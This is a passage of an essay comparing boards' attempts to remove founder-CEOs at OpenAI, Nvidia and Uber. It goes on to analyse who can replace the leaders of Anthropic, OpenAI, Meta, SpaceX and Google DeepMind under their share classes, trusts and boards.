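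Even Shear reportedly said he would leave if the board couldn't give him documentation of its reasons for removing Altman. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the company announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation of the events. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat. The share sale went ahead after Altman returned.

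The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the company's finances or the speed of development. It also found that the directors had rushed, had not warned key stakeholders and had not given Altman a chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board the day the summary was published.

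This finding did not clear Altman as fully as some of his supporters believed, because a chief executive can lose his directors' trust for good reasons without doing anything that obliges them to dismiss him. But outsiders can't tell how serious Altman's conduct was from a summary published by the company he runs.

### What witnesses said in Musk's lawsuit

Several of those involved later had to testify under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In April 2026 Murati testified that the company had been at risk of falling apart after Altman's dismissal, and acknowledged that she had had concerns about his leadership. On 4 June, at a Bloomberg conference and not under oath, she made the stronger claim that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she hadn't acted.

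Toner described Murati's role differently. According to 凤凰网科技, she testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind was blowing, without realising that Murati herself decided it. If Toner is right, the collapse Murati predicted depended partly on what she did herself. Murati was interim chief executive and had private doubts about Altman. If she had told the staff about them and asked people to stay, some might have done so.

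Sutskever had testified earlier, in a deposition in October 2025. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of the supporting material had come from Murati. He hadn't shown Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also said the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

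According to Sutskever, Anthropic and OpenAI's board discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He also recalled executives warning the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and Toner replying that this could be consistent with the mission. She had a legal point, since the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, not to preserve a company, but it was a bad argument to give employees who were wondering whether they still had jobs.

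Nobody can test whether OpenAI would have survived without Altman. Murati has reason to think her change of side saved the company, and Toner has reason to think the dismissal might have worked. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and the staff would have had to give up valuable shares to join a company that many of them didn't want to work for. Still, losing a third of its best researchers could cripple a lab, so the letter could frighten the directors even if not everyone who signed it meant to leave.

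### Nvidia, November 2026

*Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) says Huang's departure began with reports of an affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom American authorities suspected of spying for Beijing. According to the article, the Justice Department has reached no public conclusion about her, and the Chinese government denies the claim. The article reports that Huang admitted to employees on 8 November that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and that the board opened an independent investigation. It says the independent directors hired a former acting US attorney and the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz two days later to help them.

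News reports then described a second affair, with an executive who reported directly to Huang. The directors met to discuss removing him, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation*. They accepted his resignation as chief executive and director on 11 November and announced it the next day. Nvidia has always called the resignation voluntary, so this was not formally a dismissal, but the timing, after 33 years as chief executive, suggests that he resigned under pressure.

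Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement. It named Colette Kress, the finance chief since 2013, interim chief executive and said the board was starting to search for a permanent one. Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the board's first chair.

Huang wrote on X on 17 November that he would be honoured to return if the board wanted him. A few hours later, Jones opened the company's earnings call by saying that the board didn't want him back. Jones said Huang had resigned after disclosing "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, standards, and cultural norms", as quoted in Engadget's *NVIDIA's board chair says the company is not considering reinstating Jensen Huang*. Jones and Kress refused to take questions about him.

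Meanwhile, Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion. Huang was still in charge during that quarter, but Kress also raised the growth forecast for the next financial year from 70% to 75%, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia board will not reinstate Jensen Huang as chief*. "We've got this," she told analysts. Global News' *Nvidia slams the door on former CEO amid blowout earnings report* reports that leaders of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had come to Nvidia's offices to help.

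On Sunday 22 November President Trump posted that he hoped the board would rehire Huang. The directors voted unanimously to do so that day, according to a regulatory filing described in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*, and Nvidia announced the decision on Monday. Nvidia said the directors had met Huang several times and were satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead. It said they had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government", which made them confident that his return posed no risk to national security.

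The independent directors would continue their investigation, and Huang promised to cooperate. A second committee of independent directors, which the board had set up before it changed its mind, would oversee national security and export controls. Nvidia was also looking for a chief compliance officer, who would report to a board committee. Jones remained chair, and Kress went back to being finance chief.

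The announcement did not resolve the problem of 17 November, which was Huang's breach of the code of conduct. Government assurances about national security don't bear on that breach, and the directors had reinstated him before finishing their own investigation. Kathleen Day, who teaches corporate governance at Johns Hopkins University, called the decision "wallpapering over mold" in Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, an Associated Press report.

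### How much of the fall in Nvidia's shares was about Huang

In *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO following unanimous vote by company board*, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's shares fell 24% during Huang's absence, but did not give the dates it used. The figure matches the fall from the close on 12 November to the close on 20 November, the last trading day before his return. It leaves out the first day's loss, because the shares had already reacted to the resignation by the close on the 12th.

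The table compares Nvidia's movements with those of the S&P 500, again assuming an alpha of zero and a beta of 1. The closing prices come from finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 12* (2026) and *Stock Market Today, Nov. 19* (2026), and the changes on 20 November come from The Straits Times' *Wall St ends sharply lower on AI selloff*.

| Period | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
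| 12 November, when Nvidia announced the resignation | −4.3% | −0.4% | −4.0 points |
| Close on 12 November to close on 20 November | −24.3% | −9.0% | −15.3 points |
| Close on 11 November to close on 20 November | −27.6% | −9.3% | −18.3 points |
| 23 November, when Nvidia announced the return | +31.2% | +4.7% | +26.5 points |

Subtracting the market's fall therefore removes more than a third of the reported fall. But chip shares usually swing more than the index, and with a beta of 2, only about 6 points of the 24% fall would remain. On the other hand, Nvidia was one of the largest companies in the S&P 500 and helped pull it down, so subtracting the index also removes part of the effect being measured.

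A comparison with AMD, a rival chipmaker whose boss had caused no scandal, also suggests caution. AMD's shares rose 5.9% on the day of the resignation, which fits the idea that investors expected it to take business from Nvidia. But from the close on 12 November to the close on 19 November, AMD fell 16% and Nvidia fell 12%. Half of Nvidia's 24% loss came on 20 November, when the Reuters report in The Straits Times blamed Anthropic's disappointing debut and worries about the cost of AI. The American government had also announced a rule that week to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's chips.

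There are still at least two possible explanations for the part of the fall that was specific to Nvidia. Investors may have thought the company would be run worse without Huang. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq fall as Nvidia CEO’s exit rattles AI stocks* said his exit left it "rudderless". Or they may have feared that investigators would find something, such as illegal exports to China, that would hurt Nvidia whoever ran it. His resignation could have made that fear worse by suggesting that the directors knew something bad.

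The rebound doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because investors learned on the same morning that Huang was back and that the government saw no security risk. They may also have hoped that a company whose chief executive had the president's support would be treated more leniently on exports. But even after his first day back, the shares were 31% below their October record. His absence can't explain most of that loss, because the shares had already dropped 27% from the record before he resigned, according to KSL's *A drop for Nvidia's stock weighs on the US market*.

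### Uber, where the founder stayed out

Travis Kalanick co-founded the ride-hailing company Uber and ran it until June 2017. Earlier that year, a former engineer published an account of sexual harassment there, Google's self-driving car company sued Uber for stealing its designs, and a video showed Kalanick berating an Uber driver. The board hired the law firm of Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to examine the company's culture. It adopted all of the firm's recommendations, and Kalanick went on leave.

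A week later five large investors, led by the venture capital firm Benchmark, demanded Kalanick's resignation in a letter that two Benchmark partners handed him in a Chicago hotel. The five held about 40% of the votes. Kalanick argued for several hours, then resigned as chief executive but kept his board seat.

Uber had nobody ready to replace Travis Kalanick. A committee of executives ran the company for about two months. More than 1,000 of its roughly 14,000 employees signed a petition for his return, and he was reportedly telling people that he would come back as Steve Jobs had at Apple. In August his co-founder Garrett Camp had to assure the staff that Kalanick wouldn't return. Benchmark sued Kalanick that month to take away his power to fill three board seats.

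The board hired Dara Khosrowshahi, the head of the travel company Expedia, at the end of August. In September, Kalanick used his power to appoint two directors without consulting the rest of the board. The fight ended when SoftBank agreed to invest on condition that Uber abolish its supervoting shares, which greatly reduced the influence of Kalanick and his allies. Benchmark dropped its lawsuit. Khosrowshahi took Uber public in 2019, and Kalanick left the board at the end of that year.

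The founder's removal from Uber lasted, but it was slow and costly. SoftBank bought most of its stake in Uber at a price that valued the company at about $48 billion, down from nearly $70 billion. Uber's scandals would probably have lowered the price under any chief executive.

### Who can block a removal without a vote

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 | Uber, 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | Lack of candour, without examples | None for five days, then a breach of the code of conduct | Public scandals and a law firm's inquiry |
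| Successor | An interim who wanted the founder back, then another | Finance chief as interim | None for two months, then an outsider |
| Staff | Over 90% threatened to leave | Over 10,000 people who said they were staff asked for his return | About 7% asked for his return |
| Largest partner or investor | Microsoft offered jobs to the founder and his staff | TSMC helped the interim team | Benchmark led the campaign to remove him |
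| Government | No public role | The president pressed for his return | Prosecutors were investigating the company |
| Final terms | Founder back, new board, outside review | Founder back, investigation and new oversight continue | Founder out, then stripped of his extra votes |

Staff, partners and officials had no formal vote on Altman or Huang, but they had influence because directors must consider how a dismissal will affect the company. A director may be sure that the founder deserved to be dismissed and still conclude that the company can't survive without him. People outside the boardroom can therefore get a decision reversed by making it harmful enough to the company, and directors who give in are doing their duty.

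OpenAI's employees had the strongest position because they could all leave for Microsoft. A researcher who resigns alone may harm only her own career, but several hundred who expect to keep working together could take most of the company with them. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so it could have continued much of the work and never had to threaten the board.

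The equivalent campaign at Nvidia drew more signatures, but from a smaller share of employees. About 198,000 people had signed an open letter supporting Huang by 18 November, and 10,024 of them said they were current employees, according to Mint's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan*. Nvidia had about 36,000 employees at the start of 2025 and has grown since, so at most about 28% had signed, even if all 10,024 were telling the truth. The letter already had thousands of staff signatures before Jones's refusal on the 17th, and they evidently didn't stop him.

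Government pressure increased after that refusal. Trump had already said he would like Huang to keep the job, and at the weekend Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors harder, according to an anonymous source in Action News Jax. Semafor reported that Trump dialled into a board meeting. Trump wouldn't confirm the call, but TheWrap's *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return* quotes him as telling CNBC "I convinced them". He also said the directors had asked for assurances on national security.

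It was reasonable for the directors to ask, because intelligence agencies knew things about the suspected espionage that a company's lawyers couldn't find out. But the assurances came from an administration whose president had publicly taken Huang's side while the FBI was still investigating. The New Republic's *Trump Successfully Begs for Jensen Huang’s Return* reports that Trump also owns Nvidia shares. The government decides which chips Nvidia may sell abroad, so the directors had reason to keep the president happy even without a threat, and no published account says that anyone threatened them.

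Trump's influence is hard to separate from the market's. He acknowledged that the fall in share prices had "probably" affected his thinking, and the directors were watching the same prices. Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in value since the day of the announcement.

At Uber, the people with informal power mostly wanted the founder gone. Its largest backers had seen the evidence and decided he was costing them money. Drivers and passengers had no attachment to him, and no rival offered to hire his staff as a group. Benchmark's partners were also patient, which helped a lot because the founder was trying to come back.

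### What the directors could have done differently

OpenAI's board made avoidable mistakes. It had a long memo of accusations against Altman but didn't give the staff a single example. Some of the material was confidential or came from people who feared him, but the directors could have described one or two incidents without identifying anyone. Employees who heard no examples naturally assumed that the board had none, or that the dispute was about safety.

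The board should also have confirmed that Murati supported the decision. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but that didn't mean she wanted him dismissed, and she learned of the decision only the night before. A board in that position needs to ask the successor directly whether she will defend the dismissal to the staff. If she won't, the board needs to choose someone else or take more time.

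Secrecy was the hardest problem, because if the directors had consulted Microsoft and a dozen executives, Altman would probably have found out and gathered support before they could vote, as Sutskever expected. But they could have called Nadella an hour or two beforehand to name a successor and promise that the partnership would continue. They could also have told employees on the first day that the share sale would go ahead. Thrive might have refused to buy without Altman, in which case the directors would have done better to wait until the sale had closed before removing him.

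Nvidia's directors prepared better in some ways. They had hired lawyers before Huang left, and Kress knew the company well and was willing to defend the board. Their main mistake was deciding his future twice without knowing the facts. They could have put him on leave on 11 November, appointed Kress in the meantime, and promised a decision once the investigators had reported. Investors would have disliked the uncertainty, but they faced a lot of it anyway. The directors could then have told Trump that they would consider the government's evidence along with everything else.

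Jones's flat refusal on 17 November made this harder. He presumably wanted to end the speculation, but the board could no longer change its mind without embarrassment. Six days later he had to announce his complete confidence in the man he had said he wouldn't rehire.

Some people think preparation would have made no difference. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, said that Nvidia's board "knew it had no choice" about bringing Huang back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). A few days earlier, Paul Graham, who founded the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had written that everyone in technology thought the board had made a huge mistake, except the directors, who weren't in technology. However, one director, Jones, used to run Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips. Huang's reinstatement and Altman's return can look like proof that nobody can remove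 a celebrated founder.

Uber is a counterexample, and Ewens and Marx found many less famous ones among start-ups. Quiet, successful removals get much less attention than a president's phone call to a board. OpenAI's directors could also have refused to resign, since nobody had the power to remove them. They chose, sensibly, to make a deal because they didn't want to preside over an empty company. Nvidia's directors held out for longer, but they gave way while the company's business was still growing and the interim chief executive was coping.

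Removing the founder of a frontier lab would be harder than removing Travis Kalanick from Uber. Uber's main assets in 2017 were its app, its brand and its drivers, which couldn't follow him to a competitor. A lab depends on a few hundred researchers whom every rival would like to hire. Its board therefore needs the support of senior researchers before it acts, or at least a successor they would work for. It is also more likely to succeed if it acts on a documented fault that bothers employees as much as it bothers the directors.

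Altman and Huang both returned under closer supervision, so the attempts to remove them had some effect. But that supervision depends on which directors remain. At OpenAI, three of the four directors who had challenged Altman were gone within a week. At Nvidia, the directors who accepted Huang's resignation also voted to bring him back. If their investigators conclude that he should have stayed away, the same board will have to decide whether he should leave again.

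## Who can remove each lab's leader today

Altman in 2023 and Huang in 2026 answered to directors whom they couldn't outvote or replace. Some other lab leaders are much harder to remove. How secure each leader is depends on who elects the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, who can reverse a dismissal, and what would end the arrangement. Anthropic takes the longest to explain because it has given the public, its founders, its staff and an outside trust votes on different matters.

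### Anthropic's five classes of share

Public investors can buy only one of Anthropic's five share classes. Anthropic's registration statement describes what each class does, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds details about the holders.

| Class | Main holders | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
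| A | Public investors and the founders | Ordinary matters and three of the seven directors, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, which has the only share | The same matters as Class A, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | The other four directors | No |
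| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

Anthropic can raise money from large companies by selling them Class N shares, which carry no vote. Google, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, can't use these shares to vote on who runs the company. If Google sells them to an unconnected buyer, they become Class A shares. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund also holds Class N shares, so it doesn't vote either. It has 846.8 million of them, about 5% of the company, according to Lichtenberg.

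The number of votes carried by the Class F share adjusts so that it always equals 50.1% of the total, according to the Lebanese news site Libnanews, which describes the final prospectus. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the founders would own a smaller percentage of the company but keep the same share of the vote.

Anthropic's seven founders already own far less than half of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder at the end of September, counting some options and, in Amodei's case, shares that he votes for other people. That makes 1.7 billion in all. If 846.8 million shares are 5% of Anthropic, the founders have about 10% of it, or roughly 1.4% each. After giving away the 80% they have pledged, they would have about 2% between them and still cast 50.1% of the votes. Lichtenberg writes that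 a founder could give away 98% of his shares and keep his say.

Amodei doesn't control the Class F share by himself. Founder LLC gives each founder one vote, whatever their job, and a majority normally decides how to vote the share. Four founders can therefore outvote him, and he and his sister need two others to win. Libnanews reports that some decisions require more than a majority.

If the founders can't agree, Founder LLC generally divides its Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders, provided enough of them vote. The Class A holders then decide the outcome. Suppose one founder has left, the remaining six are split three against three, and Class A holders favour a proposal by 60% to 40%. Class F's 50.1% of the vote is also split 60% to 40%, so the proposal gets 60% of the total. The founders' own Class A shares count towards the Class A result, and each founder can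 vote them as he or she likes.

### The trust's four seats

The founders' 50.1% helps elect only three of the seven directors, two of whom are Amodei and his sister Daniela. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four.

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the trustees as "financially disinterested", meaning they don't profit if the company does. It is a purpose trust, which trustees run to advance a stated aim rather than to enrich particular people, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). At first the trustees could choose one of five directors, and the number was to rise to three as time passed or the company raised more money. They also had a right to advance notice of certain important board decisions. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston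 noted on an online forum that trust-appointed directors became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

Four of the five trustee seats are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. Under the rules Anthropic published in 2023, trustees choose their own successors. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In a dispute over whether a model was safe to release, the trustees would probably have to rely on experts inside the company, most of whom ultimately report to Amodei.

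The board's audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, sit on the safety and risk committee, according to KSL. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on the nominating and governance committee. If the directors discussed her brother's job, she would chair the meeting unless she stood aside. But her committee seat gives her no power over the trust's four seats, which only the trust can fill.

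### Counting the votes to replace Amodei

Anthropic's trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, Amodei, themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, because their power is over directors. They would have to go through the board.

1. The trustees agree among themselves. If a simple majority is enough, three of the four sitting trustees must be in favour. Filling the empty seat wouldn't change the number, because three is also a majority of five.
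2. The board votes. If all four directors elected by the trust want Amodei out, they win by four to three, even with both Amodeis against them. Under Delaware's default rules, four of seven directors are also enough for a valid meeting, so the other three can't prevent the vote by staying away.
3. If one of the four refuses, the motion fails by four votes to three. Directors must use their own judgement and don't have to follow the trust's wishes. But the trust can remove the one who refused, elect somebody else and wait for another vote.
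4. The founders respond. They can't remove the trust's directors, but they can keep re-electing Amodei to one of the other three seats. His successor might then have to run the company with him in the boardroom.

The trust can therefore replace Amodei without the founders' support. If all six of his co-founders lost confidence in him, they would control three seats and need a fourth director, from the trust's side, to replace him. The 50.1% doesn't by itself protect his job.

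All of this assumes that the trust can freely control its four seats. Mowshowitz describes one of them as "trickier" than the rest. If the trust could count on only three votes, it would also need the vote of a shareholder-elected director.

According to The Straits Times, a founder can lose their vote in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". If the board dismissed Amodei for poor judgement, without alleging serious misconduct, he might therefore keep one of the seven votes on who fills the remaining seats.

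### Can the founders and staff overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the founders could do much more than re-elect Amodei as a director. The filing's cover pages confirm that employees' Class E shares vote on "certain limited matters", but don't identify those matters.

Delaware's ordinary rules would make the trust hard to overrule. Anthropic would have to amend its charter to take away the trust's right to elect directors. The board would have to propose the amendment, and the trust chose four of the seven directors. The Class T shareholders would then vote separately, because their class would be losing rights, and the trust owns the only Class T share. The trust could block the change at either stage.

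A charter can avoid these obstacles by specifying in advance a vote that ends the trust's rights. Before the listing, Anthropic had a provision like this that let a supermajority of its investors terminate the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had complained that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details.

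Libnanews reports that the final prospectus has separate conditions for changing the trust's share class. Those conditions may include employees' votes, which would fit Mowshowitz's account but not prove it. Mowshowitz adds that employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. On his reading, a majority of the founders, together with employees who had pledged large stakes, could undo what the trust had done. Anthropic's employees might then be able to vote to bring back a removed CEO, as OpenAI's staff did with Altman in 2023 by threatening to leave. But this is still Mowshowitz's interpretation, and "overrule" could mean anything from reversing one appointment to abolishing the trust.

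Under Delaware law, ordinary shareholders can still sue the directors of a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit, purpose and the interests of those affected, if they hold at least $2 million worth of its shares. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares. But a judge would be very unlikely to choose a chief executive for the directors.

### When the founders' control ends

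A sunset clause ends special voting rights when a stated event occurs. Anthropic's takes effect once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. After a 450-day transition, the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it, according to Libnanews. The process takes 540 days, about 18 months, from the day the fifth founder leaves. Class E expires at the same time as Class F.

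The Straits Times reported that under a September draft, the founders' successors would also count. If the final terms allow this, the special vote could outlast all seven founders. Lichtenberg and Libnanews mention only the founders.

The trust's share does not expire. Once the founders' special vote ends, Class A holders will elect three directors and the trust will still elect four. The board will also become staggered, so public investors may need several annual meetings to replace even the directors they elect. KSL reports that if someone outside the trust obtained its share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-purpose provisions.

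### OpenAI's two overlapping boards

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that had controlled its predecessor, received the sole right to appoint the new company's directors and can remove them at any time. The Foundation then owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, but the Foundation's right to appoint directors doesn't depend on the size of its stake. The Foundation's directors still choose their own successors.

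A majority of the company's directors can dismiss Altman. If they won't, the Foundation can replace them, but nearly the same people sit on both boards. After Larry Summers resigned in November 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, were also directors of the company. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

With that membership, the Foundation's power to replace the company's board could not affect Altman's position. Replacing the board required the votes of five of the Foundation's eight directors, all of whom except Kolter were also company directors. Any five would have included at least four company directors, who could have dismissed Altman themselves because that required only four votes on the company's seven-member board.

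The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, had asked for more separation. They agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for several commitments, including one that the Foundation would have at least two directors who weren't on the company's board within a year. The second outsider could make it possible to remove Altman. Three company directors can't dismiss him on a board of seven, but with two outsiders they would be a majority of a Foundation board of eight or nine, and could replace the directors who were protecting him.

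OpenAI also made promises about safety. Kolter chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee, which can require the company to reduce a risk or stop it from releasing a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk rules would permit. The committee can therefore overrule Altman about a particular model, but it can't dismiss him. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote, while the committee's other members sat on that board when OpenAI made these promises. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, whereas the law normally requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance its mission against other interests.

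The attorneys general can't dismiss Altman either. OpenAI must notify them of significant changes in governance, and they can go to court if the nonprofit neglects its charitable purpose. The agreements set no end date for the Foundation's control, but OpenAI could ask to change the terms. A critic quoted by Fortune said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI did so because its structure was making it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

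OpenAI filed its draft prospectus confidentially, so outsiders can't yet check whether it proposes special voting rights for Altman. He has no direct equity, so to give him those rights the company would have to grant him shares or create a voting share with no claim on profits, as Anthropic did. Extra votes wouldn't secure his job as long as the Foundation alone appoints the directors. Any change the prospectus makes to the Foundation's power would therefore matter more than a new class of shares.

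### Musk and Zuckerberg elect their own boards

Musk has about 84% of the votes at SpaceX, according to an estimate in Parekh's newsletter. Zuckerberg has about 60% at Meta, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. He owns only about 13% of the company, but his shares have ten votes each. Of every 100 Meta shares, his 13 carry 130 votes. If the other 87 carry one vote each, he has 130 of 217 votes, or 60%.

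Meta's directors could dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, but he could then replace them because he controls a majority of the votes. Meta's charter lets a majority holder act in writing, so he wouldn't have to wait for a shareholder meeting. Investors who object can do little more than protest. In 2019, by activist shareholders' count, about 68% of the votes not held by insiders supported an independent chair, but the proposal failed. Zuckerberg is still both chair and chief executive.

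Zuckerberg's control has no end date. His special shares lose their extra votes if he sells them to an outsider, but he can keep those votes after he stops running the company. Meta has also warned investors that when he dies, control could pass to people he has chosen. In 2016 the board of Facebook, as Meta was then called, agreed to a limit as part of a plan to issue non-voting shares. The plan would have let Zuckerberg give away most of his wealth and keep control, much as Anthropic's founders now can. In return, he would generally have lost his voting majority if he left the company's leadership. Facebook abandoned the plan, including the limit, in 2017 after shareholders sued to stop it.

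Musk's position at SpaceX is even stronger, because he has 84% of the votes and hardly needs a special rule against removing him. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where the law may also make it harder for small investors to challenge the directors. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before suing directors on the company's behalf. In a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $30 billion of stock.

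A stated public purpose won't restrain a controlling founder for long if he can remove it. Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that the company had given up that status by May 2024.

### Hassabis has a boss

Hassabis has no special voting power at Alphabet, and Pichai could replace him as head of Google DeepMind without asking shareholders. Alphabet's directors could overrule Pichai or dismiss him. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have just over half of Alphabet's votes, so they could replace the directors, but they would have to agree because neither has a majority alone.

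Page and Brin's shares have ten votes each. Alphabet also issues non-voting shares, which let it pay staff and buy companies without diluting the founders' control. Like Zuckerberg's, the founders' shares lose their extra votes when sold to outsiders, and the arrangement has no end date.

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on the understanding that an ethics board would oversee its technology, and later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give it more independence. Google ended those talks in 2021 without agreeing to one, the Wall Street Journal reported. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group and put Hassabis in charge of both. His influence now comes from his reputation, his results and the researchers who might leave with him. That could make Pichai hesitate to remove him, but Hassabis has no vote he could use to reverse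 the decision.

### Does protected control protect the mission or the leader?

Anthropic warns investors that its structure could make it harder for shareholders to vote out directors, and that the interests of its founders and trust may differ from those of investors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. If investors can't replace the board, it is free to turn down a profitable but dangerous product, but also to keep a chief executive who is doing badly.

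The best-known criticism is *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel. It argues that even if a founder is the best leader when a company lists, there is no reason to expect this to remain true indefinitely, because markets change and founders age. One of its examples is Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties, while litigants disputed his mental competence in court.

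Bebchuk and Kastiel also thought founders would hold on to control after it had become harmful. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and would be worth $110 billion under another leader. A founder who owns 5% would gain $500 million by stepping aside. If control is worth $1 billion to him, he will stay, and the other shareholders will miss out on $9.5 billion. The less he owns, the weaker his financial reason to leave. If his shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, he needs only about 9.1% of the company's shares for a majority of the votes.

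Anthropic's founders could have much smaller stakes than that. Each would own about 0.3% of the company after meeting the charity pledge, so if its value fell by $100 billion, each would personally lose about $300 million. They wouldn't lose their own money on the shares they have given away, though they may care just as much about those, since a fall in price would leave less for the causes they support. The pledge makes it easier for the founders to put safety before profit, but also to tolerate mediocre management.

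Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed a sunset clause that would end a founder's control on a fixed date, perhaps ten or fifteen years after the company goes public, unless shareholders unconnected with the founder voted to extend it. Meta has no such clause. Anthropic's clause depends on how many founders stay, so three of them could keep the special vote for decades however the company performed.

The companies usually reply that outside shareholders are impatient. In their 2004 letter to investors, Google's founders said that extra votes would make it easier to follow a long-term plan, and pointed to newspaper companies that had used the same method to protect their independence. The New York Times, for example, has a class of shares, controlled mainly by a family trust, that elects most of its board. Meta's board has made similar arguments against shareholders' proposals for equal votes. In 2013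 Musk wrote to SpaceX's staff that he didn't want to list the company while a listing might endanger its plans for Mars. By the time it listed in 2026, he had enough votes to ignore impatient investors.

Anthropic adds that its founders are suited to steward its mission, and that the arrangements for its special shares are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to the filing, as quoted by KSL. A fixed end date would be less flexible, and it could arrive just when the founders were holding back a dangerous model that investors wanted released.

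Share returns give some support to companies with unequal voting rights. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on American technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors have also become used to unequal votes, which 41% of American companies listing in 2025 had, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. But the returns cover only the first three years, and Bebchuk and Kastiel object to what may happen much later. Part of the difference may also arise because founders with promising companies can insist on extra votes, while those with weaker companies have to accept one vote per share.

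The proposed renewal vote suits Meta better than Anthropic. Meta's shareholders can judge whether Zuckerberg has made them money, and few of them invested to support a safety mission. At a lab with such a mission, shareholders might vote out a founder for being careful. Anthropic could let its trustees decide on renewal instead, since they have no financial interest in the decision. They would still have some interest in the outcome, because removing the founders' special vote would leave the trust as the strongest power in the company.

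Anthropic's structure at least protects the company from investors without also protecting its chief executive. The trust can pursue the mission and still replace Amodei, unless founders and employees can override it. OpenAI tries to do the same with its Foundation, but the separation is weaker because the two boards have almost the same directors. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive's votes protect him from investors, so he would have to be persuaded to leave.

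| Company | Who elects the directors? | Who can dismiss the leader? | Who can overrule that? | What ends the arrangement? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four; Founder LLC and Class A holders elect three | A majority of the board | The trust, by replacing its directors; perhaps founders and employees together | The founders' special vote ends after fewer than three remain for 90 days, plus 450 days; the trust's share has no end date |
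| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | A majority of the company's board | The Foundation, by replacing the directors | No set date; the attorneys general must have notice of major changes |
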